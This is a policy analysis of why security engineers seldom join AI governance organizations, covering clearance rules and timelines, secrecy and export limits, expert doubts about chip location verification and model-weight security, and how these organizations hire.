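The risk of losing a clearance probably matters more than the need to have one. Most AI governance jobs outside government seem to require no clearance, and engineers with national security experience are among the people these organizations most want to hire. Many of those engineers would take little or no pay cut, so if few of them move, fear of losing their clearance is a plausible reason, though nobody appears to have asked them.

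### How an American clearance works

An engineer can't apply for a US clearance alone. For someone who works outside government, the process has five steps:

1. An employer sponsors the engineer for a job that requires classified information. The employer must already have a facility clearance, which is a finding that the organization itself is eligible. The contractor rules on eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, allow no employee access before then.
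2. The engineer fills in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, and gives fingerprints. The employer's security officer may check that the form is complete but can't use the answers for anything else.
3. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), examine the engineer's background. Gekker and colleagues list finances, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media, and sometimes a polygraph test.
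4. Officials weigh the results and decide whether the engineer is eligible, a step called adjudication.
5. The engineer signs a nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness. Anyone who refuses gets no access, and the employer must report the refusal.

Finding a sponsor is the first and hardest step for a small think tank because an organization, like an individual, can't apply for its own clearance. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the federal rules, a government agency or an already eligible organization has to sponsor the think tank for a facility clearance. It can do so only if the think tank needs classified access for a particular contract or agreement, or to compete for one.

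Foreign ties can complicate the application. The government checks whether a foreign interest could direct the organization's decisions, for example by choosing board members. If so, the organization may have to keep those members away from classified work or reduce its foreign income. A think tank with a British parent organization could find these changes a lot of trouble for one engineer.

Once an engineer has accepted a written job offer, the employer can request a clearance investigation before the job begins, as long as the engineer starts within 45 days of receiving the clearance. The engineer can therefore stay in the old job during the investigation, but the new employer still has an unfilled position.

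### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with clearances, reports DCSA's latest average times for applicants from private industry:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

Adjudication now takes longer than the investigation, so an engineer can wait four months after the investigators have finished.

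Figures for the whole executive branch are lower. For January to March 2026, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 148 days for high-risk positions, which include those with Top Secret clearances, and 85 days for moderate-risk positions, which include those with Secret clearances. The targets are 75 and 40 days. The report's figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases, while DCSA's figures for industry include every case, so the difference between 148 and 243 days doesn't show how much longer private applicants wait.

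None of these numbers is very reliable. For investigations alone, again leaving out the slowest tenth, the council's main report gives 67 days for high-risk cases and 49 for moderate-risk ones, but the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60 and 40 for the same quarter. GAO, Congress's auditor, has found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight. It also found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

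The council estimates that about 80 percent of workers can start their jobs after a preliminary check, before the full process ends. In the spring of 2026, that check took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 for moderate-risk ones. The estimate is based on the agencies that sent in data, and only about half did so in the previous quarter. Workers still need a final decision or temporary eligibility to read classified material. Officials can grant temporary eligibility for up to a year if they have found nothing adverse.

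The council writes that "many otherwise qualified candidates have foregone working for the government" because of the process. It doesn't estimate how many, or say whether security engineers are more easily discouraged than other applicants. An engineer with several job offers has less reason to put up with the process than someone with only one.

### What happens to a clearance after a move

A clearance is useful only while an employer needs its holder to have access. If an engineer stays with the same employer but moves to unclassified work, the employer can usually restore access later without a new investigation. An engineer at RAND, which does classified research for the Defense Department, could therefore switch to public AI work and later regain access.

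Security engineers who leave for an organization without a facility clearance have a limited time to reactivate their own clearance easily. According to *Does Your Security Clearance Expire When You Leave the Military?*, a new employer can generally reactivate it within 24 months without a fresh investigation. After that, the government has to make a new decision. Kyzer, who writes for ClearanceJobs, reports that officials have considered extending the limit to three years because they now monitor clearance holders continuously.

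Suppose an engineer leaves a cleared job for a think tank. A one-year fellowship would leave a year to find another cleared job. A two-year contract would use up the whole two-year period, so the engineer would have to start the next cleared job the day the contract ended. After three years away, an engineer returning to Top Secret work could wait about eight months at current processing speeds, and some employers would choose a candidate who could start at once.

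There is little good evidence of what a clearance is worth. A promotional guide from TWC claims that people with clearances earn 10 to 20 percent more on average, but it gives no source. At the US median pay for information security analysts, $129,180, that would be about $12,900 to $25,800 a year. Much of the difference could come from the kinds of jobs that require clearances or their location near Washington. A clearance might still be worth more to a specialist in foreign intelligence services, because the most interesting work in that specialty is classified.

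An engineer may be able to keep a clearance active while working on AI governance. Under the contractor rules, a consultant to a cleared company counts as its employee for security purposes, so an engineer could work at a think tank four days a week and consult on a classified project on the fifth. The consultant would normally have to read classified material on the company's premises. DCSA also lets a cleared organization take over a new hire's record if it reasonably expects to grant access later, even if their first project is unclassified. Both arrangements require a genuine need for access somewhere.

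Engineers can also lose a clearance for political reasons, as in the SentinelOne case. Hacking but Legal describes the risk of speaking out "when your clearance is your career". An engineer worried about this might avoid a think tank that publicly criticizes government policy, or join one only after giving up on cleared work. This is one person's view, and nobody has measured how many engineers share it.

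### Which AI governance jobs require a clearance

The UK's AI Security Institute tells applicants that vetting requirements vary by role and that some roles need none. When a job does require vetting, the usual obstacle for foreign applicants is not having lived in the UK long enough. A Counter Terrorism Check usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, as does a Security Check, the clearance that normally gives access to secret material. Developed Vetting, for top secret material, usually requires at least ten years.

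A German engineer who moved to London in October 2026 could immediately take a technical job that requires no vetting. They could expect to qualify for a Security Check in late 2028, but would normally have to wait until 2036 for Developed Vetting.

The Alan Turing Institute is stricter about some of its security jobs. Its offensive security post required eligibility for Developed Vetting, and a 12-month security post for someone with experience in scientific software required eligibility for a Security Check. The offensive security post must have had a small pool of candidates, since few people have both the skills and ten years of British residence and would work for about £50,000.

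| Job | Clearance | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical | Depends on the role; sometimes none | Almost any nationality |
| AISI, non-technical | Depends on the role; sometimes none | People who meet civil service nationality rules |
| The Alan Turing Institute, offensive security | Eligibility for Developed Vetting | Usually people with 10 years in the UK |
| The Alan Turing Institute, scientific software | Eligibility for a Security Check | Usually people with 2 years in the UK |
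| Classified research at an American think tank | At the level of the project | US citizens, with rare exceptions |
| Public research at a nonprofit | Probably none | Anyone who can get permission to work |

The last row covers most of the jobs at organizations such as IAPS, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It is an inference, because nobody seems to have counted how many of their job advertisements mention a clearance. These organizations write mainly for the public, and a nonprofit without a facility clearance couldn't give even a cleared engineer classified material, so it would have little reason to require a clearance.

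A clearance makes some jobs easier. With one, an engineer who advises officials on chip security could attend a classified briefing and learn which attacks the government has seen. 80,000 Hours recommends being able to obtain a clearance because it "keeps important options open", but lists this under "a few other things that help", below security skills and management experience.

Clearance requirements therefore can't explain much of the shortage at nonprofits. Open Philanthropy's long search for a security expert also suggests this, since Zabel and Muehlhauser gave seven reasons why it failed and none was a clearance requirement. Such requirements could explain more of the hiring difficulty at government institutes, and engineers' reluctance to let a clearance lapse could affect hiring at both kinds of organization.

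### What a cleared engineer can't bring along

An engineer who has defended classified systems may know things about foreign attackers that have never been published. The duty to protect that knowledge continues after the engineer leaves the job and after the clearance lapses.

Secrecy rules limit what the engineer can say about the questions a think tank wants help with. For example, an engineer may know from classified work that a foreign agency can extract secret keys from a certain kind of chip, while the think tank is about to recommend a location check that relies on those keys. The engineer can't reveal the attack, and even saying confidently that the scheme will fail could give something away. The safest course is to look for published research that supports the same conclusion. If there isn't any, the engineer may have to stay quiet and let colleagues publish a recommendation that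 won't work.

Most of what makes such an engineer valuable isn't secret, though. Habits learned from experience, such as asking who holds the keys or how an insider would get around a check, are safe to use anywhere. An engineer can also draw on criminal indictments and security companies' reports, which describe many state-backed attacks in detail.

For the rest of their lives, people who have had access to the most restricted American intelligence usually have to submit anything they write about related subjects for government review before they publish it. Agencies such as the CIA have their own rules for former staff. People with an ordinary Secret clearance normally only have to check with an official if they are unsure whether something is classified.

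Prepublication review checks drafts for secrets. Under the standard agreement for restricted intelligence, the government promises an answer within 30 working days, or about six weeks. That is tolerable for a long report but may be too slow for a memo on a bill that a committee will vote on next week. The agreement also forbids the engineer from showing the draft to people without the right access until the review is over. A think tank that circulates early drafts among its staff for comment would have to change how it works or give the engineer subjects far from their old job.

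Skipping the review can be expensive even if the text contains no secrets. In 1980, the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's book profits because he had not submitted the book for review, although the government did not claim in the case that it revealed classified information.

Engineers who never did classified work have none of these problems, and neither do most engineers at frontier AI companies and cloud providers. Private employers also have confidentiality agreements, but those mainly protect the company's information and don't usually give the company a lifelong right to review a former employee's writing.

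### Citizenship and export controls

Citizenship is a harder limit than the clearance process, because foreign applicants can't overcome it by completing more paperwork. Federal agencies, including CAISI, generally hire only US citizens into permanent jobs. For contractors, eCFR sets out one exception to the citizens-only rule for classified work, a limited authorization for a foreigner with rare skills that a contract urgently needs. A senior official must approve it, and no suitable US citizen can be readily available. The authorization doesn't cover top secret or intelligence information, which would include most of the material about state attackers.

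A foreign specialist with the right visa or permanent residency can still work at an American think tank and contribute to public research, though some meetings with officials will be closed to them. Britain is more open, since AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor visas. A hardware specialist from India who wants to work for a government on AI may therefore find a job more easily in London than in Washington.

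Export controls can restrict foreign staff even when nothing is classified. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. The rules exempt permanent residents and information that is already published.

Most policy research uses published information, so these rules rarely affect it. They matter when a think tank examines something a company has not made public. If a chip manufacturer shared the unpublished design of a location check, a Chinese citizen on a work visa might need a license to see it, while an American colleague would not. The organization could keep that person off the project, but if they are the team's only hardware specialist, there may be nobody else to do the work.

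### Proposals to vet company staff and share secrets

*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 paper by Gekker and colleagues, proposes bringing parts of the clearance system into AI companies. Its experts ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness. Most technology companies' checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, so they offer little protection against a foreign intelligence service. The paper cites North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

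The paper describes two ways to do the checks. The government could extend formal clearances to researchers in sensitive roles, or run selected parts of the investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Either way, people with access to model weights would face repeated checks. The paper warns that overly strict vetting could slow research and make companies "less attractive to top talent". Foreign engineers would probably find checks without a clearance much easier to accept.

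AI companies also need cleared staff to see classified intelligence about the people trying to steal from them. The paper recommends that the government share more of this intelligence, and information sharing ranked second for importance. Some of the paper's proposals wouldn't require a clearance. Under one of them, the NSA's AI Security Center would give companies unclassified information about how foreign states target their employees.

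If frontier AI companies obtained facility clearances, they would benefit most, along with the specialist firms they would hire to help with vetting. Governance organizations might even lose out, because an engineer leaving the NSA could join an AI company and keep a clearance active, at a far higher salary than a think tank could pay. A think tank would benefit more from unclassified warnings, if the government published them, because its engineer could cite them in a report.

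## Do security experts believe the mechanisms can work?

Some security experts think the technical safeguards behind AI governance proposals are dangerous, easy to defeat, or unlikely to be used. Their arguments are serious, though each has at least a partial answer. Whether these doubts keep engineers out of AI governance organizations is much less certain, because there seems to be no survey of people who turned down this work and no public statement from any of them.

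### A way in for the government

The oldest doubt comes from disputes over encryption. Those who hold it assume that if a government can get into a system, someone else will eventually find the same way in, and that no agency can guarantee its keys will stay safe. If they are right on both points, government access makes every user less secure, including those the government wants to protect.

The US government tried to build such access into the Clipper chip, which it announced in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. Each call carried a block of data from which officials could recover that call's key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the chips checked this block with only a 16-bit checksum, so a forged block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.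 A computer could try forged blocks until one passed, giving the user strong encryption that officials couldn't read. The government later abandoned the program.

The best-known statement of the doubt is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by 15 cryptographers and security experts, including Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and Bruce Schneier. US and British officials were then asking for access to encrypted messages. *Keys Under Doormats* argued that companies would have to give up good practices, such as deleting keys right after use, to provide this access. It also argued that access would make systems more complex, and so more likely to contain flaws, and that whoever held the keys would become an obvious target.

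David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, applied the argument to AI chips in August 2025. Nvidia says he spent more than ten years in technology and security roles for the US government. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and cites Clipper as the precedent. He says a kill switch is like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after the sale. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to publish this. Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over alleged backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

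Supporters of chip tracking reply that reporting a location is different from remote control. CAIS Action Fund points out that a check based on signal travel time would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and reveal nothing about its computations. Clipper, by contrast, let officials decrypt people's conversations. A location check also needs no stored key that unlocks the owner's data, the target that most worried Abelson and his co-authors.

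Reporting and control are technically different, but the legal barrier between them is weaker than supporters suggest. CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, says only that nothing in the act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or geofencing (Huizenga, 2026). It also preserves the department's other powers under export control law, so an official who wanted a shutdown function might look for authority there. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets a draft more strongly, as a ban on features that could disable a chip without due process.

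The political barrier to turning reporting into control is weaker still. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that Representative Bill Foster's original plan in 2025 combined tracking with a rule to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Industry resistance had already stalled or diluted earlier proposals for kill switches, according to Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, will propose next year that each advanced processor verify an operating license before it connects. Engineers who fear that reporting will lead to control can point to his plans.

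Collecting location data also creates a security risk, though a smaller one than a remote off switch would. CAIS Action Fund says the data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion, but Huizenga's version lets the Commerce Department keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. Thieves who copied that record couldn't switch any chips off, but they would know where to find much of the world's advanced AI hardware outside the United States.

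Buyers may distrust a tracked chip regardless of what it can technically do. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the argument that tracking could drive foreign customers away from American technology. Explaining that reporting a chip's location is different from controlling the chip may not reassure a government that suspects the United States of hiding something.

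### When the adversary owns the machine

Blaze's attack on Clipper let the chip's own user escape monitoring but gave outsiders no new way to listen in. The same worry applies to the owners of AI chips. A state that owns them has laboratories, plenty of time, and spare chips to practice on.

Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn concluded in *Tamper Resistance* (1996) that "trusting tamper resistance is problematic". They discussed products such as pay-TV cards, which a company hands to customers who would benefit from defeating them. Researchers have since broken many kinds of protected hardware once they had physical access to it. A country that imports AI chips also has physical access to them and would benefit from defeating their protections, and it has a far larger budget than a pay-TV customer.

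Defenders of the mechanisms reply that verification can work even if someone can break the chip, as long as cheating leaves traces or is too expensive. Under Huizenga's version of the act, the Commerce Department could require a report, including any evidence of tampering, whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. An owner who unplugged a chip would therefore attract attention.

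Combining several checks also helps. Nvidia plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery as well as use software, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, though it hasn't disclosed any penalties. If an inspection and a software check each independently missed a diverted chip 30 percent of the time, both would miss it only 9 percent of the time. The benefit shrinks if one trick defeats both, such as bribing the employee who runs the software and shows the inspectors around.

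The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. Suppose each fake has a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. For 1,000 chips:

chance that every fake holds = 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

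A smuggler who has to fake each chip's location separately, with a 1 percent chance of failing each time, would almost certainly get caught at least once over a large number of chips. But if a single program fakes all the locations with the same 1 percent chance of failing, the smuggler has a 99 percent chance of getting away with everything. A security engineer would therefore want to know whether an attack has to be repeated for each chip or can be written once and used on all of them. Extracting a separate key from every chip in a laboratory is slow and expensive, while copying a program costs almost nothing.

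Huizenga's version would require the Commerce Department to do this kind of analysis. Within two years, the department would have to estimate the cost of defeating the protections "at-scale". It would also have to say whether new protections might slow the chips down or introduce vulnerabilities.

To reassure people who worry about backdoors, Huizenga's version says the act doesn't direct the department to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the chip, but those changes could provide some of the strongest protection against the chip's owner. The act would probably rely first on software, inspections and signed statements. Of these options, signals from the chip are the hardest to evade, according to MIT Technology Review, as reported by Infobae. CSET concluded in September that they were also the cheapest.

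Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is a limited test of whether the mechanisms can work. An open-source program on the customer's servers collects data without changing anything and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool can also confirm cryptographically that a component is genuine, but only for the two newest of the three chip generations it supports. Nvidia has not said exactly how it will establish locations during audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 140,000 that CAIS Action Fund says smugglers took to China in 2024 alone, and the number covered is little evidence of how many diversions it would catch.

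The reply is much stronger for export controls than for a treaty between rival states. Smugglers need a profit, so a check that makes each chip more expensive to move can put them out of business. A government that wants to break a treaty may not care about the expense, and it controls the buildings, the power supply and the inspectors' visas. Treaty verification would need to rely more on evidence that the government doesn't control. Location is also only part of the problem, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them. Avellar and Grunewald recognize this limit by treating checks on who uses a chip, and for what, as separate categories.

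### Stopping a determined state

A third doubt is that even an AI company that wants to protect its model weights may be unable to stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing them, however much it reasonably spends. A state can hack the company, recruit an employee or tamper with a supplier, and the company has to guard against all of these while its researchers use the weights every day.

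The computer scientist James Mickens gave the best-known version in *This World of Ours* (2014), a humorous column for USENIX. He sorts all threats into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and not-Mossad. He writes that a good password and some common sense will probably be enough against ordinary criminals, but that nothing will help against Mossad. His serious point is that expensive defenses may be wasted, because they can be more than a company needs against criminals and still too little against a state.

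RAND's 2024 report on model weights separates security against leading state hackers into two levels. Level 4 is for their ordinary operations, which RAND describes as roughly equivalent to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. Level 5 is for their top-priority operations, which are more like 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. A state with thousands of possible targets can't spend $1 billion on each, so a company that reaches level 4 gains some protection even if it can't reach level 5.

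Graded levels also let regulators require more protection as models become more dangerous. A company with a modest model could stop at level 3, while one whose model could help build weapons would have to reach a higher level. If companies were rated only "secure" or "not secure", skeptics would be right that most could never pass.

The RAND report supports much of the doubt about the top level, since it says that protecting weights from the most capable attackers will take significantly more investment over the coming years. The experts who ranked the priorities in Gekker and colleagues' 2026 paper seem to agree. Their top priority by importance was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which would matter less if defenses alone were enough. They ranked joint investment by governments and AI companies sixth, to pay for protection that no organization could achieve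 alone.

Other entries on the list show how much work is left. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing model weights, ranked eighth for importance, still needs to be designed and built. Specifications for the most demanding kind of red-teaming, ranked second for cost-effectiveness, don't exist yet either. Until they do, a company can claim a high level without facing an attack that would test the claim.

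Chaver lists further reasons for pessimism in a post meant to recruit security engineers. A superintelligent AI might evade any protection, security might be hopeless because of its cost or because people are easy to persuade, and better security could help concentrate power in a few hands. She calls these views "reasonable" but still thinks the work deserves serious consideration. She argues, among other things, that security will matter most if researchers fail to make AI safe before it becomes dangerously capable.

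### Do policy proposals change anything?

An engineer could accept every technical reply and still expect the work to be ignored. Companies adopt most AI security commitments voluntarily and can withdraw them. Schneier similarly argued in 2016 that the market would not secure internet-connected devices and government had to, because neither buyers nor sellers cared when a badly secured camera was used to attack somebody else. The theft of a powerful AI model could likewise mostly harm people who have no contract with the company that lost it.

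Chaver's two success stories, RAND's report on model weights and location verification, are the obvious reply. Both hold up in part.

Her claim that RAND's report appears in companies' safety policies is clearly right for Google DeepMind. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly in line with a numbered RAND level for each dangerous capability it covers. But Google DeepMind warns in the same document that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other companies do something similar. The recommendations also don't show that the company has reached those levels.

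Anthropic's policy shows how easily a company can change a security commitment. In May 2025, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that one of its security standards had to stop. About a week later, it applied that standard to a new model. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the change, but nobody outside the company could have prevented it. RAND's report has given companies and their critics a common scale, which makes it easier to notice when a company weakens a commitment but doesn't prevent the company from doing so.

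Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, two months before the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. That complicates Chaver's short account of location verification, in which an IAPS proposal reached the plan and then became an Nvidia feature. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, later connected the act to the plan, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Foster also brought his own expertise as a former particle physicist who has designed chips. He told Reuters in 2025 that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and the independent technical experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

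Nvidia took up the idea in stages, as pressure on it grew:

- In December 2025 it presented its monitoring software, which Nvidia described as "opt-in".
- In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported a claim that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.
- On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialized AI cloud providers outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports.

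The November 30 announcement came days before Nvidia's chief executive had to answer senators' questions about smuggling, and while prosecutors were investigating one of the company's customers. Political pressure explains the timing better than a two-year-old think tank paper does. The IAPS paper probably still mattered, because officials under pressure tend to adopt designs that somebody has already worked out, but its contribution is hard to separate from everyone else's.

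Nvidia's requirement also weakens one of its own arguments. Reber had defended phone-tracking features as optional and under the user's control, but Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for the affected cloud providers. It still can't disable a chip, so Nvidia hasn't contradicted its objection to kill switches. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls the company's new openness to limits on chip exports a notable shift.

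### From a voluntary feature to a law

The Chip Security Act would go further by making some kind of check compulsory. As of early December 2026, it was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March, and by November the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott became the last lawmaker to approve its inclusion in the final defense bill. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that negotiators made minimal changes to the act. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

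The act has become more flexible along the way:

| | Original bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's version, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A reliable way to tell whether someone has diverted the chip, which can include audits |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year, after a study of the options |

The left column comes from ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). The extra time and wider choice of methods could produce a better rule, or one that requires little more than paperwork. Huizenga's version also lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much and other conditions are met. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative explanation, so a waiver would be slower and more public than a change to a company's own policy.

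### Does doubt keep engineers away?

The four doubts are easy to find in print, but no security engineer seems to have said publicly that they turned down a job at an AI governance organization because the mechanisms won't work. The claim that these doubts stop engineers from applying is therefore an inference from the arguments.

The available evidence gives little support to the inference that security engineers stay out of AI governance because they doubt the mechanisms can work. Zabel and Muehlhauser did not list disbelief in the work among the reasons Open Philanthropy's search failed, though a candidate for that job wouldn't have needed to believe in chip tracking. Chaver lists arguments against security work but doesn't say whether anyone gave them as a reason for declining it.

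Doubt can even draw experts toward policy. Fifteen experts who thought government access was a bad idea responded by writing a policy report, *Keys Under Doormats*. They kept their jobs at universities and companies, which may be more typical than leaving. A skeptic may be willing to spend a few weeks criticizing a proposal but not three years working at the organization promoting it.

The effect probably also depends on what the engineer doubts. An engineer who thinks chip tracking is dangerous has a reason to oppose it publicly, while one who thinks it is futile has a reason to ignore it and work on something else. An engineer who only doubts that anyone will adopt a think tank's ideas may prefer to build defenses at a frontier AI company, so this doubt seems most likely to affect career choices.

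Even so, skepticism can't explain why engineers who never heard about the job didn't take it. Doubt could strongly influence the few who seriously consider governance work and still explain little of the overall shortage. An organization could learn more by asking candidates who withdraw whether they expected the work to succeed.

### What proposals lose without skeptics

If doubt does keep security engineers away, governance organizations lose the people most likely to find flaws in the mechanisms. The remaining staff would tend to be those who already believe the mechanisms can work. They might be as intelligent and honest as the skeptics, but they would have less reason to spend a month trying to break a colleague's design.

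The Clipper chip shows why criticism is more useful early in a design. Blaze found the weak checksum the year after the government announced the chip, when it had already committed to the design. A skeptic with access to the plans could have pointed out the problem while it was still easy to fix, or persuaded officials to drop the idea. Chaver similarly writes that organizations developing new defenses need people who can attack those defenses as skillfully as a state would.

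A favorable conclusion is also more believable when it comes from a skeptic. If an engineer known for criticizing hardware protections tests a location check and reports that faking it would cost $20,000 per chip, officials can take the figure more seriously than the same figure from an advocacy group.

AI governance organizations may soon need security engineers more urgently. If the Chip Security Act becomes law by the end of December 2026 with the deadlines in Huizenga's version, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress its study by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and finish them by the end of that year. During this process, it would have to consult experts in hardware security, firmware and privacy. Manufacturers can send their own engineers, but a think tank without a security engineer would have to find one within a few months or leave the technical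 questions to others.

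## How do these organizations hire, and what could they change?

The most detailed account of the hiring process is an interview study posted on the EA Forum in 2026. The researchers interviewed 18 professionals who were trying hard to enter AI safety, and 7 organization leaders and talent specialists. The professionals had an average of 15 years of experience in fields such as technology, law and government.

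One organization received 670 applications for a single post. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 56 hours. At 30 seconds per résumé, the time one interviewee gave, it would take less than six hours but leave little chance of understanding an unfamiliar career. Many applicants were probably unsuitable, and some sent résumés that matched the advertisement too closely to be authentic. But one hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage.

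Good candidates could still wait a long time. One senior professional applying to manage a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with leaders, and a work trial. Interviewees also described organizations that would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that mostly tested how well a candidate knew the AI safety community. Candidates did better if they had attended its events, taken part in its programs and learned its vocabulary. An engineer who has spent 15 years defending a cloud provider could care a great deal about AI risk and still do badly on these questions.

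The sample is small and probably leans toward people with complaints. Most of the professionals came forward after reading *AI safety is maturing*, an earlier article by the same team about how hard the field is to enter. The researchers also didn't separate those who had found a job from those still looking. The study isn't specific to security or governance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material, notes that direct evidence on governance hiring is scarce.

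### Why employers are so cautious

MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, offers an explanation based on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical organizations have too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they look for candidates who can work almost alone from the start. A bad hire takes up supervision time that the organization can't spare. The best evidence that someone can work alone is a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has worked with them, which employers weigh more heavily than credentials, interviews or publications.

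Hiring through trusted recommendations is a sensible way to find reliable machine-learning researchers, many of whom have a former supervisor or collaborator in the field. It works badly for security engineers. If an organization's staff and their friends have never worked with a senior security engineer, nobody they trust can recommend one, and the organization could end up without any.

MATS Research interviewed only a few governance organizations, so the shortage of supervisors may be less severe or take a different form in them. For example, a think tank may have plenty of senior policy staff but none who can supervise a security engineer's technical work.

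### Judging expertise that nobody on staff has

An organization without a security expert can't easily tell whether a candidate is one. Suppose a think tank's director asks two candidates whether a location check would stop chip smuggling. One says confidently that strong encryption will take care of it. The other asks who holds the keys and how much the smuggler can spend, and won't answer yes or no. The second answer is much better, but a director with no security background may prefer the first.

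These organizations also find it hard to learn from mistakes in hiring security engineers. An engineer who sets up bad defenses may look successful for years because nobody has attacked them yet, or because nobody has noticed the attack, whereas a policy analyst's bad memos will soon draw complaints.

The new hire may also see the organization's most sensitive information. At a testing institute, this could include unreleased models and ways around their safeguards. At a think tank, it might be confidential interviews with officials or an unpublished attack on a chip. Open Philanthropy had both worries during its failed search in 2018 and 2019.

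A simple calculation shows how the two worries interact. Let *p* be the chance that a candidate turns out well, *B* the benefit if so, and *C* the cost if not. Hiring beats leaving the post empty when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a candidate has a 70 percent chance of being a good hire, the organization should hire them unless a bad hire would do more than 2.3 times as much harm as a good one would do good. That much harm is unlikely from someone who reviews published proposals, but quite possible from someone who controls every account on the network. An organization can lower the risk without learning more about the candidate by starting them on public research and giving them access to sensitive systems later. This won't work for a job that mainly involves protecting those systems.

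### How the UK government hired technical staff

The best-documented success in technical hiring for AI governance is the UK's AI Security Institute. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the responsible government department had one AI researcher (AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*, 2024). The institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 (Hogarth, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024) and more than 30 by May. It now puts its technical staff at over 100.

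The UK AI Safety Institute appointed well-known research leaders early. Yarin Gal came from Oxford in 2023, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led a team at Google DeepMind, joined in early 2024. Their appointments gave researchers who knew their work a reason to take a new government body seriously, and gave the institute people who could judge technical candidates.

In 2024 the Civil Service Commission, which regulates British civil service hiring, also began to let the institute fill a small number of posts without the fair and open competition normally required. The institute's candidates were used to companies that took about a week from application to first day, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The permissions, called "Class Approvals", covered whole types of job, so the institute did not need to argue for each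 person separately.

In return, candidates had to pass several technical and behavioral interviews, and the institute had to report how it used the approvals. The commission allowed more exceptions as it gained confidence in the process and has since extended the approach to other organizations. The account comes from the regulator that designed the scheme and doesn't include how many people the institute hired this way or how long it took. Most of the first 23 researchers had probably joined before the scheme began.

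The AI Security Institute's usual hiring process for technical posts is fairly short. Applicants submit a résumé and a brief statement, then take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews.

Money also helped the British institute grow. In October 2024 it had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while its American counterpart had $10 million and about a dozen staff (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). The British institute could also offer access to leading AI models before their release, which few employers can. It is impossible to say how much of its growth came from these advantages rather than from better hiring practice.

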